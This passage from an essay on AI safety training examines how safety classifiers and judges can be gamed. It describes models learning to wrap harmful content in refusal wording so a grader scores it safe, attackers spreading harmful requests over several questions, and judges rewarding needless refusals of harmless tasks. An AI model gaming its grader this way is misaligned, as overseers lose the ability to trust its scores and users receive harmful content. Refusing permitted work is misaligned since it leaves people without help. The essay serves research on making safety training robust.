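OpenAI's matched pair of models came closer to doing so, and an outside group could repeat that experiment on an open model. The group would train two copies on the same requests, rewarding one with full marks for correct refusals and the other with the product of its safety and helpfulness scores. Specialists would then count the harmful details in the answers and rate their severity. The Qwen team's experiment on Qwen3-4B, which rewarded both safety and helpfulness, covers part of this, but its answers were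 judged by a classifier, and classifiers miss some kinds of harm.

### When refusal wording misleads the grader

One such blind spot concerns refusals. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a short refusal sentence into responses already labeled harmful and changed nothing else. Safety classifiers, the models that developers use to filter harmful responses, then often rated the responses safe.

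The likely cause is the training data. WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, contains 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A classifier can do well on such data by labeling anything worded like a refusal "unharmful".

The table shows the share of harmful responses that each classifier caught at first but missed with at least one of three added sentences. The control sentences contained no refusals.

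| Classifier | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The top three were trained on the two datasets with almost no harmful refusals. The Nemotron classifiers were trained on data that included 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which explained the harm or offered an alternative instead of simply refusing. A refusal sentence affected these classifiers little more than a control sentence did. Feng and colleagues also found the weakness in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't published the composition of their training data. Smaller versions were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

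Feng and colleagues tested the classifiers as filters, not as sources of reward. The same error could matter more in training, because the model can learn to write whatever the classifier misses, whereas filtering doesn't change how the model writes.

How much the model gains from the classifier's error depends on how the developer scores refusals. WildGuard-7B missed about 33% of the harmful responses as written and about 70% when they contained the most misleading sentence. The table below uses these rates as the harmful responses' average safety scores. It assumes helpfulness scores of 0.9 for the harmful answer and 0.35 for a refusal with redirection, and that the classifier always passes the redirection.

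| Answer | Reward for safety alone | Safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harmful answer with refusal wording | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Refusal with redirection | 1.00 | 0.35 |

A real refusal still earns the most when the reward scores only safety, so the model has no reason to include the harmful content. If the reward also scores helpfulness, the harmful answer with refusal wording earns more than the redirection. The same grader error therefore does more damage when outputs are scored for helpfulness, which supports the critics' case.

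OpenAI uses its own reward models, which Feng and colleagues didn't test, so the calculation doesn't describe OpenAI's training. But a response in CCDH's 2026 test has the same structure. ChatGPT said it couldn't create menus for extremely low calorie limits, then gave hypothetical examples of such menus. Many things could cause such a response, including how the researchers worded the request.

Developers can look for the problem before training by giving the grader harmful answers that also contain refusal wording. They can also repair an existing classifier. Feng and colleagues cut the average failure rate of seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a small number of internal components in each, with little effect on their ability to recognize real refusals. A repaired classifier could still have other flaws that a model could learn to exploit during training, so people would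 need to keep reading samples of the highest-scoring answers.

### Harm spread over several answers

A grader can also judge every answer correctly and still miss the harm. Suppose the policy allows an answer to contain up to a fifth of what an attacker needs. Five answers to five different questions could then supply all of it, and each would earn a full safety score.

Refusal training has the same weakness if it judges each request separately, since five innocent-looking questions would get five full answers. Scoring outputs makes the weakness somewhat worse for requests that look suspicious, because a model that always looks for a safe part to answer gives the attacker a little to build on each time, where a refusal would give nothing.

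Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If 2% of answers contain a harmful detail and the errors are independent, a conversation with 20 answers has about a one in three chance of containing at least one harmful detail.

In CCDH's 2026 test, researchers asked for meal plans with lower and lower calorie limits, down to zero, and got them all in under six minutes. A strict grader could have failed the more extreme plans individually, so this isn't a pure case of accumulation. But each request differed only slightly from the one before, which may make it harder for a model to identify where to stop.

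A grader could read the whole conversation and score the latest answer by what all the answers so far give the user. The first four answers in the example would pass and the fifth would fail, which would teach the model to stop there. A single reward for the whole conversation would be less precise, because GRPO would give all five answers the same advantage and training would also discourage the first four, which were harmless by themselves. Neither method helps if the user starts a new conversation for each question, since only a system that tracks the account could connect the conversations.

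The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) suggests that models can resist gradual pressure. It ran 420 multi-step attacks, and the share that produced harmful responses ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two thirds on the most permissive. Anthropic's model was at the low end, and Google's Gemini was near the high end at 62%. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer the most helpful answer within its policies. If Anthropic still trains its models this way, rewarding helpfulness is compatible with strong resistance. However, the audit tested finished products, so it can't show which part of training made a model resistant.

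### Agents that stop halfway

A partial answer from a chat model is often a safe compromise, but an agent acts through tools, and half an action may be worse than none. An agent that moves half of a company's customer records to a new system and then refuses to continue could leave both systems unusable. An agent working for a stalker might look up the victim's address before it refuses to send a message. If the grader reads only the final message, a polite refusal earns full marks in both cases.

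Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by having the judge model compare whole trajectories, which include the agent's reasoning, every tool call and the final message. Attempts earn points by beating one another, so a refusal can score anywhere from 0 to 3.

The judge's instructions differ from OpenAI's on partial help. On a harmful task, the agent should refuse immediately, and "trying to complete the task in a safe manner is not allowed." A correct refusal earns full marks. On a harmless task, the agent should never refuse, even if its tools fail. When it is unclear whether a task is harmful, the judge should prefer help to refusal.

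The judge didn't always follow the rules. In one training example, a user made a harmless request for a summary of recent research on sound therapy.

| Attempt | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Found and summarized a research file | 2.5 | +1.26 |
| Refused | 2.0 | +0.63 |
| Gave general information | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| Listed frequency ranges without a source | 0.5 | −1.26 |

With advantages calculated from the points alone, training would encourage the needless refusal and discourage two harmless answers. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was too conservative here.

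They trained four open models this way. The next table gives each model's results on AgentHarm before and after training.

| Model | Harm score | Refusals of harmful tasks | Refusals of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% |

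Training made Qwen2.5 much safer. Phi-4, which had refused almost half of the harmless tasks, became more useful and somewhat less safe. The two Qwen3 models mainly became more likely to refuse harmless tasks, although Qwen3-4B also completed 85% of the ordinary tasks in another test, up from 44%.

Chance also had a large effect. In six repeats of the Qwen2.5 training with identical settings, the harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 and refusals of harmless tasks ranged from 8% to 31%. The run with the lowest harm score also had the most needless refusals, so the reward didn't determine the balance between harm and needless refusals.

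Giving a model a clear way to refuse can matter as much as training it. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5 a refusal tool and instructions inviting it to consider safety, its recorded refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 91% and its harm score fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Its refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from 0% to 24%.

The results also give a rough idea of how much harm agents do before they refuse. The trained Qwen2.5 model didn't refuse 13% of the harmful tasks, and its average harm score on those was 0.52, so they account for about 0.07 of its overall score of 0.09. The other 0.02 must come from tasks that count as refused, presumably because the agent had already taken some harmful steps. In the six repeats, refused tasks account for an average of about 0.01 of an overall 0.10. Rounding makes both estimates uncertain, but they suggest that late refusals caused only a small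 part of the harm and that most came from tasks the agent never refused.
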